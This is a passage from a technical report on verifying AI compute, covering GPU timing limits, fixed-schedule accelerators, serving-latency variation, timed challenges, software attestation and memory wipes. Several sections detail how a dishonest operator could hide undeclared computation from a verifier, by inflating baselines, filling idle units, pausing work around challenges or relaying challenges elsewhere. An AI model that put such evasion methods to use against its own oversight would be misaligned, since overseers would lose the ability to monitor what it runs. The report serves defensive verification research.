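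One assumption is that other programs do not interfere with the one being analysed. GPUs can run several programs at once or switch between them, and *RTGPU* (2025) cites studies in which sharing made running times more variable. In *Protecting real-time GPU kernels on integrated CPU-GPU SoC platforms* (2017), competition for memory slowed GPU work by up to 230%. That experiment used a small embedded chip whose CPU and GPU share memory, so the figure does not carry over directly to a data-centre GPU.

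Real-time engineers include delays caused by other programs in the upper limit on a program's running time. *GCAPS* (2024), for example, analyses worst-case response times when programs take turns on an embedded NVIDIA GPU. A verifier should usually exclude these delays and include only those that the declared work causes itself. If the operator declares that one program has the chip to itself, the verifier wants to detect any undeclared program that slows it down, and an allowance for other programs would leave time for undeclared work to run within the limit.

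Kernels belonging to the same task can still delay each other unpredictably, as Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism*. They control how these kernels run in parallel and depend on each other, then derive a safe limit on the group's completion time. Their method reduced the worst-case completion time by up to 32.8% compared with existing methods. Warps within a single kernel also compete for memory. Jeanmougin and colleagues assume that they do not, but say this assumption is unlikely to hold in practice.

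**No timing anomalies.** A *timing anomaly* occurs when a locally faster event makes the whole program slower. Wilhelm and colleagues describe one on the Motorola ColdFire 5307, a processor that predicts which way a branch will go and fetches instructions in advance. If the next instruction is already in the cache, the processor may go on to fetch instructions from a wrongly predicted branch, filling the cache with useless instructions. If the next instruction is not in the cache, the delay can prevent that fetch, and the program may finish sooner.

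NVIDIA GPUs should be free of this anomaly. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* reports that the hardware issues SASS instructions in order, without branch prediction or speculative execution. But memory accesses can still finish out of order, and scheduling can also cause anomalies.

Suppose jobs B and C each need the same arithmetic unit for three cycles. B must wait for a memory access, A, while C is ready at cycle 3. A five-cycle job, D, can start on another unit once C finishes. If A takes four cycles, C goes first, D starts at cycle 6, and the program finishes at cycle 11. If A takes only two cycles, B is ready first and occupies the unit until cycle 5. C then finishes at cycle 8 and D at cycle 13, so the faster memory access makes the program two cycles slower.

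An analyser that assumed the slow access was the worst case would set the upper limit at 11, which an honest run could exceed. Assuming that the fast access was the best case would also be unsafe, because it would set the lower limit at 13 when a run can finish in 11. GPUs constantly choose among ready warps, so ruling out such anomalies would require a detailed model of the scheduler and memory. The formula that Jeanmougin, Carle and Rochange propose is safe for any scheduler that issues an instruction whenever a warp is ready, but only under their other assumptions, including a memory system without interference.

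Until these problems are solved, a verifier of GPU work would probably have to measure execution times instead. It could run the declared program many times on a trusted chip, take the longest time and add a margin. This is common in industry, but the longest observed time may be below the true worst case, so too small a margin risks false accusations. A larger margin gives the operator more time to hide unauthorised computation.

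### Chips whose compiler fixes the schedule

Much of the uncertainty comes from hardware that chooses the next instruction and the source of its data at run time. An accelerator can instead leave these choices to the compiler. *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross et al., 2020) describes one such chip, Groq's first-generation tensor streaming processor.

The chip has no caches, and no circuits that decide between competing requests while a program runs. It keeps data in 220 mebibytes of on-chip memory, and the compiler knows where each item is at every cycle. Data move across the chip at a fixed rate, one register per cycle, and instructions meet them at planned times. The time an instruction takes is

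$$T = N + d_{\text{func}} + \delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of tiles that execute the instruction in turn, $d_{\text{func}}$ is its own delay and $\delta$ is the time the data need to travel to the next unit. All three are known before the program starts. With 20 tiles, a delay of 4 cycles and a distance of 10 registers, the answer is 34 cycles every time.

Adding up such times gives the running time of a whole program. Abts and colleagues report that they could determine the exact latency of each layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, and that performance was precisely predictable from run to run. From the ResNet50 results, they projected that two larger models with the same structure would process 14,300 and 10,700 images per second. These are the manufacturer's own claims, but if they are correct, the upper and lower limits on a fixed program's running time are almost the same, so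 a run that took even slightly too long would need an explanation.

A program with exact timing can still contain hidden work. The compiler gives an idle unit an instruction to wait for a stated number of cycles, which the designers say is probably the chip's most common instruction. An operator could replace some of these waits with hidden work if the data and memory it needed were available, and the altered program would finish on exactly the same cycle as the declared one.

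The fixed schedule makes this spare capacity easy to count. A verifier with the declared machine code could list the idle cycles of every unit and calculate how much hidden arithmetic might fit. On a GPU, the verifier would have to estimate that amount from peak rates. The verifier would still have to check that the chip ran the declared code, for example with attestation or timed challenges, to learn whether those cycles were idle.

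The verifier would also have to check the chip's clock speed. The 2020 paper gives a nominal speed of 900 megahertz but quotes some performance figures at 1 gigahertz. A program of 900,000 cycles takes 1 millisecond at 900 megahertz and 0.9 milliseconds at 1 gigahertz. If the verifier believes the chip is running at 900 megahertz, an operator who runs it at 1 gigahertz gains 0.1 milliseconds per run.

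Large models need many chips, and these do not share a clock. *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) describes a design for up to 10,440 chips. The chips exchange counter values every 256 cycles, start their programs together and pause during long runs to correct for drift. In 100,000 measurements on each of seven links between neighbouring chips, a signal took between 209 and 228 cycles to arrive. This variation is small and measurable, so a verifier could allow for it with little loss of precision.

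To fix the schedule, the compiler has to know the communication pattern in advance, which the designers say is possible for most of the workloads they have in mind. The verifier also depends on the runtime system, the software that loads a program onto each chip and starts the programs together. An operator who controls this software can load undeclared code, or run another program between two declared ones.

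Faults can also lengthen a run. The links correct simple transmission errors without changing the schedule, but after a serious error the runtime system repeats the whole inference. An operator could report a fault that never happened and use the time for hidden work, so the verifier would need fault records that the operator cannot forge. The design also keeps one of the nine eight-chip nodes in each rack as a spare in case of breakdowns, or one node in 33 in a leaner arrangement. Work on a spare node would not delay the declared program, so the verifier would have to monitor the spares separately.

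## Variable latency, batching and scheduling

A compiler can fix a schedule only for work that is specified in advance. When a server answers users' questions, the length of an answer isn't known until the answer ends, and the mix of requests changes at every step. GPUs also add delays. An honest operator's running times therefore vary, often by far more than a modest amount of hidden work would add, so a dishonest operator can blame the extra time on normal variation.

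A source of variation hides unauthorised computation better when the verifier cannot check it. Random variation averages out over many steps, but averaging does not expose a false explanation, such as an operator's claim that users' conversations were longer than they were.

### Delays that depend on the request

Answer length is the most obvious source of variable latency, because a language model normally generates one token per decode step. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, estimated answer lengths from a second GPU in the same server by timing how long the model kept the shared host memory busy. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths. A verifier who knows how many tokens the model generated can divide the response time by that number, so variation in answer length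 does little to hide unauthorised computation. But reasoning models may generate thousands of tokens that the user never sees, and the verifier would need a reliable count of those too.

Each new token also requires reading the *attention cache*, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. Suppose a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights stores 128 kibibytes of cache per token, as Llama 3.1 8B does, and serves 64 users at once on an NVIDIA H200, whose memory moves 4.8 terabytes per second. Reading the weights takes 3.3 milliseconds per step. Reading the caches adds 1.8 milliseconds if each conversation is 1,024 tokens long, and 14.3 milliseconds if each is 8,192. A step that generates 64 tokens can therefore take 5.1 or 17.6 milliseconds, depending on conversation length.

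This effect is weaker in some newer models. *VelServe* (Datta, Khare and colleagues, 2026) found that step time barely grew with conversation length in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which compresses its attention cache. An operator running such a model could not plausibly blame long conversations for a large delay.

A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. If each token uses 8 experts in a layer, a step for four users must fetch the weights of 8 to 32 experts, so the amount of data can vary fourfold. When the experts sit on different chips, the step also waits for the chip that received the most tokens. The verifier could check this explanation by rerunning the requests through the same model, because the tokens and weights determine the choice of experts, apart from small rounding effects.

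In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single step, keeping those before the first mistake and adding one of its own. Predictable text therefore takes less time to generate. If the small model drafts four tokens at a time and each is acceptable with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the large model produces an average of 3.4 tokens per step, and a 300-token answer takes about 89 steps. With a probability of 0.6, the average is 2.3 tokens and the answer takes about 130 steps. To check a claim that poor drafts slowed an answer, the verifier would need both models.

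Even the values being multiplied can affect the running time, because they change the chip's power draw, and a chip at its power limit lowers its clock speed. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that an A100's power varied by up to 67% when the same matrix multiplication used different values. The multiplication also ran about 4% slower with random values than with fixed ones, according to a review of these experiments in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). *Hot Pixels* (2023) reports that the clock of an Apple M1's built-in GPU settled at a lower speed when the operands contained more ones.

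Operand values do not always cause a delay. The Olmo-core review also covers experiments by Gregersen and colleagues in which these values changed power use by nearly 40%. Their main A100 tests used a matrix size chosen to avoid consistent throttling, and the average running time stayed the same to within microseconds. Delays from operand values therefore seem able to hide unauthorised computation mainly when a chip is close to its power limit, which is more likely in training or prefill than in decode.

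### Delays caused by other work

Continuous batching makes each user's delay depend on everyone else's requests. Early serving systems instead waited for a whole batch to finish before admitting new requests, so places stood empty behind the longest answer, as *GAUSS* (2026) explains. Datta and her co-authors model the duration of a step as

$$t = a + c_p p + c_d b + g\sum_i C_i k_i + \epsilon.$$

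Here $b$ is the number of requests in decode and $p$ is the number of prompt tokens in prefill. The sum accounts for conversation length, because each group of $C_i$ new tokens attends to $k_i$ earlier ones. The fixed term $a$ and the coefficients $c_p$, $c_d$ and $g$ depend on the model and hardware. The remainder $\epsilon$ includes delays caused by the host computer.

The prefill term can exceed all the others. If the scheduler allows many prompt tokens per step, a step that includes part of a long prompt can last close to a second, whereas the median step for DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 10.6 milliseconds. *Decode-Latency Feedback Prefill* (2026) points out that every user in the batch waits for the slow step, even if no requests are queueing.

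Operators can limit these delays by splitting prompts into chunks or running prefill on separate GPUs, but neither makes step times constant. In an eight-GPU deployment with separate prefill, Datta and colleagues found that any decode step that admitted new requests took 170 to 185 milliseconds, however many it admitted. They also tested Medha, a scheduler that uses predicted times to try to keep every step within 150 milliseconds, but between 1.4% and 4% of its steps took longer, depending on the model.

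Sharing a GPU adds another source of variation, because equal shares may not perform equally. Manufacturers disable defective processors on each chip, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found four different patterns among 28 H200s. When two programs ran side by side, one program's throughput varied with the set of processors it received, by a factor of up to 1.18 on an H200 and 1.33 on the newer B200. An operator could attribute such a difference to an unlucky allocation. The verifier could check this explanation by mapping the chip's processors, which the researchers can do in under a minute.

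Even programs on separate GPUs can delay each other. Song and colleagues showed that heavy traffic from one GPU to the host's memory slows another GPU's reads from that memory, typically by 80 nanoseconds per read in one test. Such delays do little to hide unauthorised work that stays in the GPU's own memory.

Slow chips matter more in large jobs, where every chip waits for the slowest. If one chip in a thousand takes 20% longer, the other 999 are idle for a sixth of every step. Kimpson and colleagues cite evidence from production clusters that such slowdowns can last for a whole job. Overheating GPUs, busy host processors and congested networks can cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. A fault in one chip could thus create spare time across the cluster, and the verifier would have to test the chip to know whether the fault was real.

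### Hidden work on idle units

Hidden work does not always lengthen a step by its own running time, because it can use arithmetic units that decode leaves idle.

The H200 in the earlier example takes 3.3 milliseconds to read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights. At its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, it does the arithmetic for one token in 0.016 milliseconds. Serving one user therefore keeps the arithmetic units busy for about 0.5% of the step, ignoring the attention cache. This agrees with *LIMINAL* (2025), which models several chip designs and finds tensor utilisation of 1% or less for small batches.

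Serving more users adds arithmetic without adding weight reads, because all the requests in a batch share one pass over the weights. With 64 users the arithmetic units are busy for 31% of the step, and with about 206 they are busy throughout. Long conversations lower these percentages because they add much more time for reading the caches than for arithmetic.

Let $C_{\text{dec}}$ and $Q_{\text{dec}}$ be the declared operations and memory traffic in one step, and $C_{\text{hid}}$ and $Q_{\text{hid}}$ the hidden ones. If the two jobs overlap perfectly and use the same number format, the step takes

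$$t = \max\left(\frac{C_{\text{dec}} + C_{\text{hid}}}{F},\; \frac{Q_{\text{dec}} + Q_{\text{hid}}}{B}\right),$$

where $F$ is the peak arithmetic rate and $B$ the memory bandwidth. As long as the second term is larger, hidden arithmetic adds no delay. Hidden memory traffic adds its full transfer time, $Q_{\text{hid}}/B$.

Suppose the operator adds two multiplications of 8192 by 8192 matrices to each step that serves 64 users. These multiplications take 2.2 trillion operations, more than twice the declared number, so the chip does about three times as much arithmetic as declared. The declared and hidden arithmetic together take 3.26 milliseconds. The hidden matrices also add about 0.8 gigabytes of memory traffic, which lengthens the step from 3.33 to 3.50 milliseconds, a slowdown of only 5%.

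Other hidden work would cause a larger delay. Running a second model of the same size for a single user would mean reading another 16 gigabytes of weights, which would double the step time. The optimiser step in full training would probably compete with decode for memory bandwidth too.

Hidden work that uses the declared model's weights avoids most of this traffic. An undeclared user of the same model adds only 0.016 milliseconds of arithmetic and the traffic for one more attention cache. *LoRA* fine-tuning has the same advantage because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In *DeltaServe*, Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built a system that puts the forward pass of LoRA training into ordinary inference batches. A separate process runs the backward pass and yields when users need the chip.

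Chen and her co-authors tested their system on a recorded workload from the software company Nutanix, with an average load of about 60% of capacity. Every user request met its latency target while the fine-tuning ran. A competing system, LLMStation, met the targets for 85% of requests and did about a third as much fine-tuning. Chen and her co-authors want to use idle hardware and do not try to conceal the training, but their result means that prompt answers are no evidence that a chip is running only inference. Latency targets are also a crude test, because steps can slow down noticeably and still meet them.

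Real chips fall short of perfect overlap. *Towards High-Goodput LLM Serving with Prefill-decode Multiplexing* (2025) warns that two jobs that split the processors still compete for memory bandwidth, which can make them miss latency targets. The position of data in memory also affects throughput. When prefill and decode shared an H200, Fan and colleagues raised decode throughput by 14.3% by keeping each phase's private data in the nearer half of the memory.

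Declared work can also use up the idle capacity. *GAUSS* describes how chunked prefill runs on arithmetic units that decode leaves free, so an operator who mixes the two phases efficiently has less spare capacity for undeclared work. Chips reserved for decode have the most spare arithmetic capacity.

### Detecting a small slowdown

Suppose honest step times have a standard deviation of 20% of their mean, and hidden work makes every step 2% longer. One step says almost nothing, but the average of $n$ independent steps has a standard deviation of only $20\%/\sqrt{n}$. For a false-alarm rate of 1% per test, the alarm threshold must be 2.33 of these smaller standard deviations above the honest average. For a 95% chance of detection, the slower average must be another 1.64 above the threshold. The verifier therefore needs

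$$n = \left(\frac{(2.33 + 1.64)\times 0.20}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}600$$

steps. At 3.3 milliseconds each, they take about five seconds. The 5% slowdown from the two hidden matrix multiplications would need only about 250 steps, or less than a second.

These numbers hold only if the steps are independent, but Datta and colleagues found that delays from the host computer arrive in bursts. If 90% of each step's deviation carries over to the next, the test for a 2% slowdown needs 19 times as many steps, or about 30,000, which still takes less than two minutes.

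Differences that last for a whole job are a bigger problem. If jobs differ in average speed by a standard deviation of 5%, the verifier cannot distinguish a 2% slowdown caused by hidden work from a slightly slow chip, even with a million steps from one job. The verifier would need to average over about 100 jobs, and the operator might not run that many.

The test also requires the verifier to know the honest average. Let $\mu$ be the step time when the declared work runs efficiently and alone, and $d$ the delay that hidden work adds. Suppose the steps were already slower by $s$ when the verifier recorded its baseline, and the operator later removes that delay to make room for hidden work. As the number of steps grows, the measured difference approaches

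$$(\mu + d) - (\mu + s) = d - s.$$

More data make the estimate of $d - s$ more precise, but they don't separate $d$, which the verifier wants to know, from $s$. If the operator slowed the baseline by 5%, it can later add the two matrix multiplications to every step without changing the average step time, whether the verifier measures 1,600 steps or a billion.

The operator can slow the baseline by choosing inefficient settings, without running any hidden work. An operator who declared such settings would seem incompetent rather than dishonest. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) tuned an inference system for different kinds of traffic. In the worst case, responses to one kind of traffic took 4.17 times as long per token under settings chosen for another kind as they did under the right settings.

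The verifier could record a baseline on its own hardware, but the load would have to match, and differences between individual chips would make the comparison less precise. Datta and her co-authors give each step a safety margin so that late steps stay rare. The margin they measured offline was 9.4 milliseconds, but live traffic required about 48 milliseconds. At one request per second, only 48% of requests met their targets with the offline margin, compared with 99.6% with the live one. A verifier who used offline recordings to set an alarm for late steps could easily accuse an honest operator. The time floor doesn't depend on recordings, but it may be far below the times that honest software achieves.

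### Reducing the variation

The least disruptive remedy is for the operator to log the composition of every batch. The verifier can then predict each step's duration from the formula and examine only the difference between the actual and predicted durations. If this reduces the standard deviation from 20% to 5%, the test for a 2% slowdown needs about 100 steps instead of 1,600. Logging should add little overhead because serving software already has the information. Datta and colleagues' scheduler logs the time and contents of each step and refits the formula every 500 steps.

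But fitting the formula to the operator's own data brings back the baseline problem, because a hidden job that adds the same delay to every step would increase the estimated fixed time per step, $a$. The operator could also exaggerate the length of prompts or conversations, so the verifier would need independent counts, perhaps from a network tap. The log could also expose users' private information. Song and colleagues could infer from generation time alone whether some models had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955.

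Two further remedies come from research on making a model's outputs reproducible. GPUs round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last bits of the result. Batching can change that order, and a tiny difference can eventually lead the model to choose a different word. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used serving system, the model's final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 maths problems.

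*Batch-invariant kernels* always add a request's numbers in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Systems with *fixed shapes* keep faster kernels but run them on batches of constant size, filling empty places with dummy tokens. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed shapes for decode and processes each prompt separately. *BlockLock* (2026) tests a similar approach. The table gives the time each method took as a multiple of standard serving.

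| Measurement | Fixed shapes | Batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|
| One decode step for 32 requests (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Average latency over eight datasets (*BlockLock*) | 1.05 to 1.07 | More than 2 |
| Latency per token, existing deterministic modes (Xin and colleagues) | Not tested | 1.67 to 10.3 |
| Latency per token, tuned for the traffic (Xin and colleagues) | Not tested | 1.04 to 1.17 |

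Performance overhead depends heavily on how busy the server is. With a single active request, Zhao and colleagues' method became slower than batch-invariant kernels once it padded the batch to more than 64 places. Using batch-invariant kernels for only some requests may not reduce the overhead much. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which only one of 11 requests needed reproducible output, but the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56%.

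Fixed shapes prevent the number of requests in a step from affecting its timing, but conversation length and expert routing can still change how long the step takes. An operator could also replace the dummy tokens with undeclared requests without adding much time, so the verifier would have to check that this had not happened.

Batch-invariant kernels let a verifier who re-executes a request on matching hardware and software compare the results bit for bit, but they do not make running times constant. They may also give the operator more time to hide work. In Zhao and colleagues' test, a decode step took 88.4 milliseconds with batch-invariant kernels and 19.4 milliseconds with standard ones, so an operator who declared batch-invariant kernels but secretly ran standard ones would gain 69 milliseconds per step.

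Re-execution would catch this substitution if the two versions produced different bits, which they often do. But Xin and colleagues found 18 tuned configurations for one model's expert layers that produced the same bits as the conservative configuration in SGLang's deterministic mode. If an operator declares the conservative configuration but runs a faster one that matches it, comparing outputs will not reveal the time saved.

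Locking the clock speed removes the timing variation caused by clock changes, provided the verifier can check the lock and the chosen speed is low enough to avoid throttling. A lower clock speed slows memory-bound work only a little. *Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale* (2024) reports that, in GPU benchmarks, lowering the clock limit barely changed running time once the data no longer fitted in the cache.

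On chips that only decode, locking the clock at a low speed could also reduce the capacity available for hidden work. With 64 users, the H200 in the example uses 31% of its arithmetic capacity. Halving the clock speed of the arithmetic units would halve their total capacity but should leave the step time at 3.3 milliseconds, because memory bandwidth would still limit it. Spare capacity would fall from 69% of the original peak to 19%. The lower clock speed would roughly double the time for compute-bound prefill, so it would suit operators who run prefill and decode on separate chips.

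Constant-time padding removes the most timing variation, by making every step last as long as the slowest permitted one. Cryptographers use it to stop attackers from learning secrets through timing, but it would hinder a verifier because it conceals hidden work just as effectively. It would also make most steps much slower. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash's steps all lasted 150 milliseconds, the median step would take 14 times as long as it does now, and the chip would have no declared work for most of that time. Padding could help a verifier only if the chip had to fill the wait with work that the verifier could check.

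## Timed challenges set by the verifier

Filling a chip's idle time with work helps a verifier only if the verifier can check that work, which is simplest when the verifier sets it. In a *timed challenge*, the verifier sends an unpredictable task that needs all of the chip's arithmetic units or most of its memory, then times the answer. A late or wrong answer suggests that something else was using the chip. Unlike a declaration, a correct answer shows that some machine did the task.

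### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the task is to multiply two 32,768 by 32,768 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100, which takes at least 71 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. In earlier trials, the verifier found that an honest chip takes about 90 milliseconds and that messages take 1 to 3 milliseconds to travel to the chip and back.

1. The verifier picks a random number, sends it to the operator and starts a clock.
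2. The GPU expands the number into two matrices, using a rule that both parties know. The operator could not have prepared the answer, because it did not know the number.
3. The GPU multiplies the matrices, and the operator returns a *hash* of the product, a short string that would almost certainly change if any entry changed.
4. The verifier stops the clock and compares the time with a deadline of 95 milliseconds, made up of 90 for the work, 3 for the network and 2 for ordinary variation.
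5. The operator sends the product itself, about 4 gigabytes, and the verifier checks that it matches the hash and is correct.

The verifier can check the product without repeating the multiplication. Monfared and colleagues, who used matrices of this size in their own tests, relied on Freivalds' algorithm. If $C$ is the claimed product of $A$ and $B$, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and tests whether

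$$A(Br) = Cr,$$

with some tolerance for rounding. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so five rounds let through at most one wrong product in 32. Five rounds need about 2,200 times fewer operations than the multiplication.

The deadline gives the operator some slack. An operator whose chip takes 90 milliseconds and whose messages take 1 millisecond has 4 milliseconds to spare. If the operator's code ran at the chip's peak rate, it would have 23 milliseconds to spare, almost a quarter of the permitted time. A less predictable network would require a later deadline, so the verifier benefits from being close to the chip.

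### Software-based attestation

Timed challenges come from *software-based attestation*, a way to check the code on a device that has no trusted hardware. In SWATT (2004), the device reads its memory in an order that depends on the verifier's random number and returns a checksum of what it read. Malicious software that has altered the memory must intercept these reads and substitute the original contents, which delays the answer. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2022) notes that SWATT checks the whole memory and therefore takes too long on systems with large memories. Pioneer (2005), built for Intel's Pentium 4 processor, checks only a small function, which then sets up a clean environment for the program the verifier wants to run.

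*On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) presented attacks on the leading methods of the time. One type of attack compresses the legitimate code to make room for malicious code. Another, return-oriented programming, assembles a malicious program from fragments of legitimate code. In 2012, El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues wrote that the earlier software-only techniques lacked concrete security guarantees. Research on embedded devices still continued, and *RealSWATT* (Surminski, Niesler and colleagues) adapted software-based attestation to devices that must meet real-time deadlines.

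Ivanov and colleagues applied the method to NVIDIA's A100. Their verifier runs in an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of the host's processor, and sends a random number to each of the GPU's 108 processors. The GPU then runs a program that computes a checksum of its own code. The program uses every processor and all the registers, the chip's fastest storage, so that any other program would slow it down. A read from main memory takes roughly 250 to 500 clock cycles, and while it waits, the program does arithmetic that also contributes to the checksum.

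The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009, and ran at 99% of the chip's peak performance. Ivanov and colleagues set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. When they added a single do-nothing instruction to the program's loop of 428 instructions, the average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and even the fastest run, at 0.4966 seconds, just missed the deadline. They put the false-alarm rate at about 0.5% per check and repeat any check that fails. At one check a minute, an untampered GPU would fail about seven first checks a day.

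This sensitivity applies only to a version without one of the planned defences, meant to stop an operator from running an altered program while computing the checksum over a clean copy. The full design tries to do this by rewriting some of its own instructions as it runs, but it reached only 75% of peak performance, which leaves room for extra instructions. Adding an inner loop restored full performance, but the checksum then took 12.4 seconds and a server with two AMD processors needed more than eight minutes to verify it. Ivanov and colleagues considered this impractical, but they think a chip vendor could use its knowledge of the hardware to produce a faster self-modifying version.

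Even the simpler version takes 21.6 seconds to check on the AMD server, so checking 1,000 GPUs once an hour would keep six such servers busy. The design also relies on the enclave being secure and does not cover physical attacks on the processor that contains it. Monfared and colleagues cite several practical attacks on such enclaves, so a verifier that does not trust the machine's owner would probably want its own device next to the GPU.

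### Puzzles for an untrusted GPU

Monfared and colleagues designed four challenges that do not require the verifier to trust the host or the GPU. Three are arithmetic puzzles, each of which stresses different parts of the chip.

In the hash puzzle, the GPU must find an input whose hash falls below a target. It can only do this by trying many inputs, and each attempt also uses memory. The matrix puzzle is a similar search built on matrix multiplication, so it occupies the tensor cores. In the third puzzle, the GPU repeatedly squares a very large number. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot speed up a single chain of squarings, but the GPU can work on hundreds of chains at once.

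The time needed to solve a search puzzle depends on luck. It follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so one slow answer is weak evidence. To detect a 20% slowdown 95% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the verifier would need to average the solving times of about 460 puzzles. The squaring puzzle's times are much more consistent, and its difficulty grows almost in proportion to the number of squarings.

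Monfared and colleagues then ran the puzzles alongside language models. On an NVIDIA T4, a small model using about 2 gigabytes of memory slowed the hash puzzle moderately, and one using about 9 gigabytes slowed it more. The squaring puzzle responded to programs that used the general arithmetic units. On an H100, the matrix puzzle responded to programs that used the tensor cores. A verifier could therefore combine puzzles to estimate which parts of the chip another program is using. But the researchers set no formal thresholds and did not measure false-alarm or missed-detection rates. Their models were ordinary and competed with the puzzles for resources, whereas an operator hiding a program could design it to yield those resources to the puzzles.

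### Contention as a signal

These slowdowns are an example of *contention*, in which programs delay each other by using the same hardware. Contention lets a program detect a neighbour by timing only its own work. Song and colleagues inferred the length of a model's answers from another GPU's memory delays, and found that the signal depends on how the neighbour uses memory. Their probe perfectly distinguished a neighbour writing 4 gigabytes per second across a large region of host memory from one writing at the same rate to a small region. Writes to the small region left the probe's reads close to their idle speed.

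When the two programs used separate memory controllers, the circuits that handle requests to memory, the delay fell from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one. The probe also failed to detect a production serving system that moved data in short bursts. Contention can therefore reveal an active neighbour, but a probe that detects no contention does not show that the rest of the machine is idle. The operator usually decides where programs run, so it could keep hidden work away from the verifier's probe.

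### Memory challenges

The fourth challenge that Monfared and colleagues tested occupies memory instead of arithmetic units. The verifier first stores 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100, which usually has 80 gigabytes of memory. At unpredictable times it sends a new random number, and the GPU must compute a hash that depends on both the number and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to read the data over a slower link.

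In 550 measurements, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in host memory than when it was on the GPU. A 72-billion-parameter language model pushed part of the stored data off the GPU, and the answers came noticeably later. The difference remained detectable when the challenge came from a remote machine.

Monfared and colleagues report that the challenges slowed the declared model negligibly over ten minutes, because the GPU is free between them. The loss of memory can affect a busy service much more. An empty 80-gigabyte chip can hold the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and about 488,000 tokens of conversation. When the challenge takes up 60 gigabytes, only about 30,500 tokens fit, so the chip can serve only a sixteenth as many users at once. Hidden work could also use the 20 gigabytes left for declared work, and an operator could split a large hidden model across many chips.

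### Wiping memory

Stored data that fill all of the memory also erase its previous contents. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) proposes using this to wipe a machine and prove the wipe. The verifier loads random noise until the memory and disks are full, then asks for samples from random positions. Noise cannot be compressed, which closes one of the gaps that Castelluccia and colleagues exploited. If the operator secretly keeps 1% of the space, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including some of the missing noise. A wipe would destroy the unfinished state of a hidden training run, unless the operator had a copy elsewhere and could bring it back past the verifier's network monitors.

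The operator might instead fetch the missing samples from another server. Cankaya estimates that this takes 1 to 2 microseconds, compared with 70 to 200 nanoseconds for a local read. A well-placed probe should be able to tell the two apart, because timing noise on a carefully tuned connection is about a tenth of the longer delay. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration over a network, and notes that the probe has to be close to the memory. One probe per server could be expensive. Physically disconnecting the server during the wipe would prevent it from fetching samples from elsewhere.

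The engineering firm Amodo Design has run initial tests on H200s. From this work, samdorey's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a GB200 system, which uses NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, would take about 24 hours, mainly because disks are slow to write. Wiping one compute tray without its disks would take about 43 minutes. A daily 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of the machine's working time, and a weekly 24-hour wipe would take up 14%. Skipping the disks makes frequent wipes practical, but data from a hidden training run could remain on a disk unless the verifier removed or sealed the disk.

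### Pausing hidden work

A passed challenge covers only the time the chip spent answering it. Ivanov and colleagues start the user's program directly from the checked code, so nothing else can take over in between, but their guarantee ends when the program does. That is enough for a user who wants one program to run correctly, but an inspector also needs to know what the chip does the rest of the time.

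Sending challenges at random times may not catch an operator who can pause hidden work quickly. If pausing takes 1 millisecond, the operator can wait for the matrix challenge to arrive, give it the whole chip and still meet the 95-millisecond deadline. Random timing works better for memory challenges, because restoring displaced data is slow. Moving 60 gigabytes back from the host takes almost a second at 64 gigabytes per second, roughly the limit of the H100's link to the host.

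The random schedule of challenges also affects the chance of detection. Monfared and colleagues wait between 0 and 120 seconds after each challenge, with every time equally likely, so hidden work that displaces the data for more than two minutes is certain to meet a challenge. But the operator knows when the last challenge came. If it displaces the data for only the next 30 seconds, the chance of a challenge is 25%. An exponential schedule with the same average wait of 60 seconds would raise this to 39%, because the risk of a challenge would not depend on the time since the last one. Monfared and colleagues see no practical advantage in the exponential schedule, but it is more likely to catch such a session if it lasts less than about 96 seconds. It is less likely to catch a longer one because it sets no maximum wait.

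To limit hidden arithmetic, the verifier can instead send puzzles continuously and require a minimum rate of correct answers. If declared work uses 40% of the chip's arithmetic capacity and the puzzles use another 55%, only 5% remains for hidden work in the same number format. The verifier must also check that the declared work was done, because the operator could skip it to make room for hidden work. This approach keeps the chip constantly close to full power. In Monfared and colleagues' tests, continuous puzzles raised power and memory use and noticeably slowed the declared model. An occasional half-second checksum takes far less of the chip's time, under 1% if it runs once a minute, but the operator can pause hidden work while it runs.

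### Relayed answers and faster code

The operator might also pass the challenge to another machine. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so each spare millisecond before the deadline allows a round trip to a machine up to 100 kilometres away. The SAGE deadline is 2.3 milliseconds above the average time. That may rule out a distant data centre, but not an identical GPU in the next rack, which would add only microseconds. Ivanov and colleagues suggest shortening the checksum until the margin is smaller than the network delay, but this would be difficult inside a single building.

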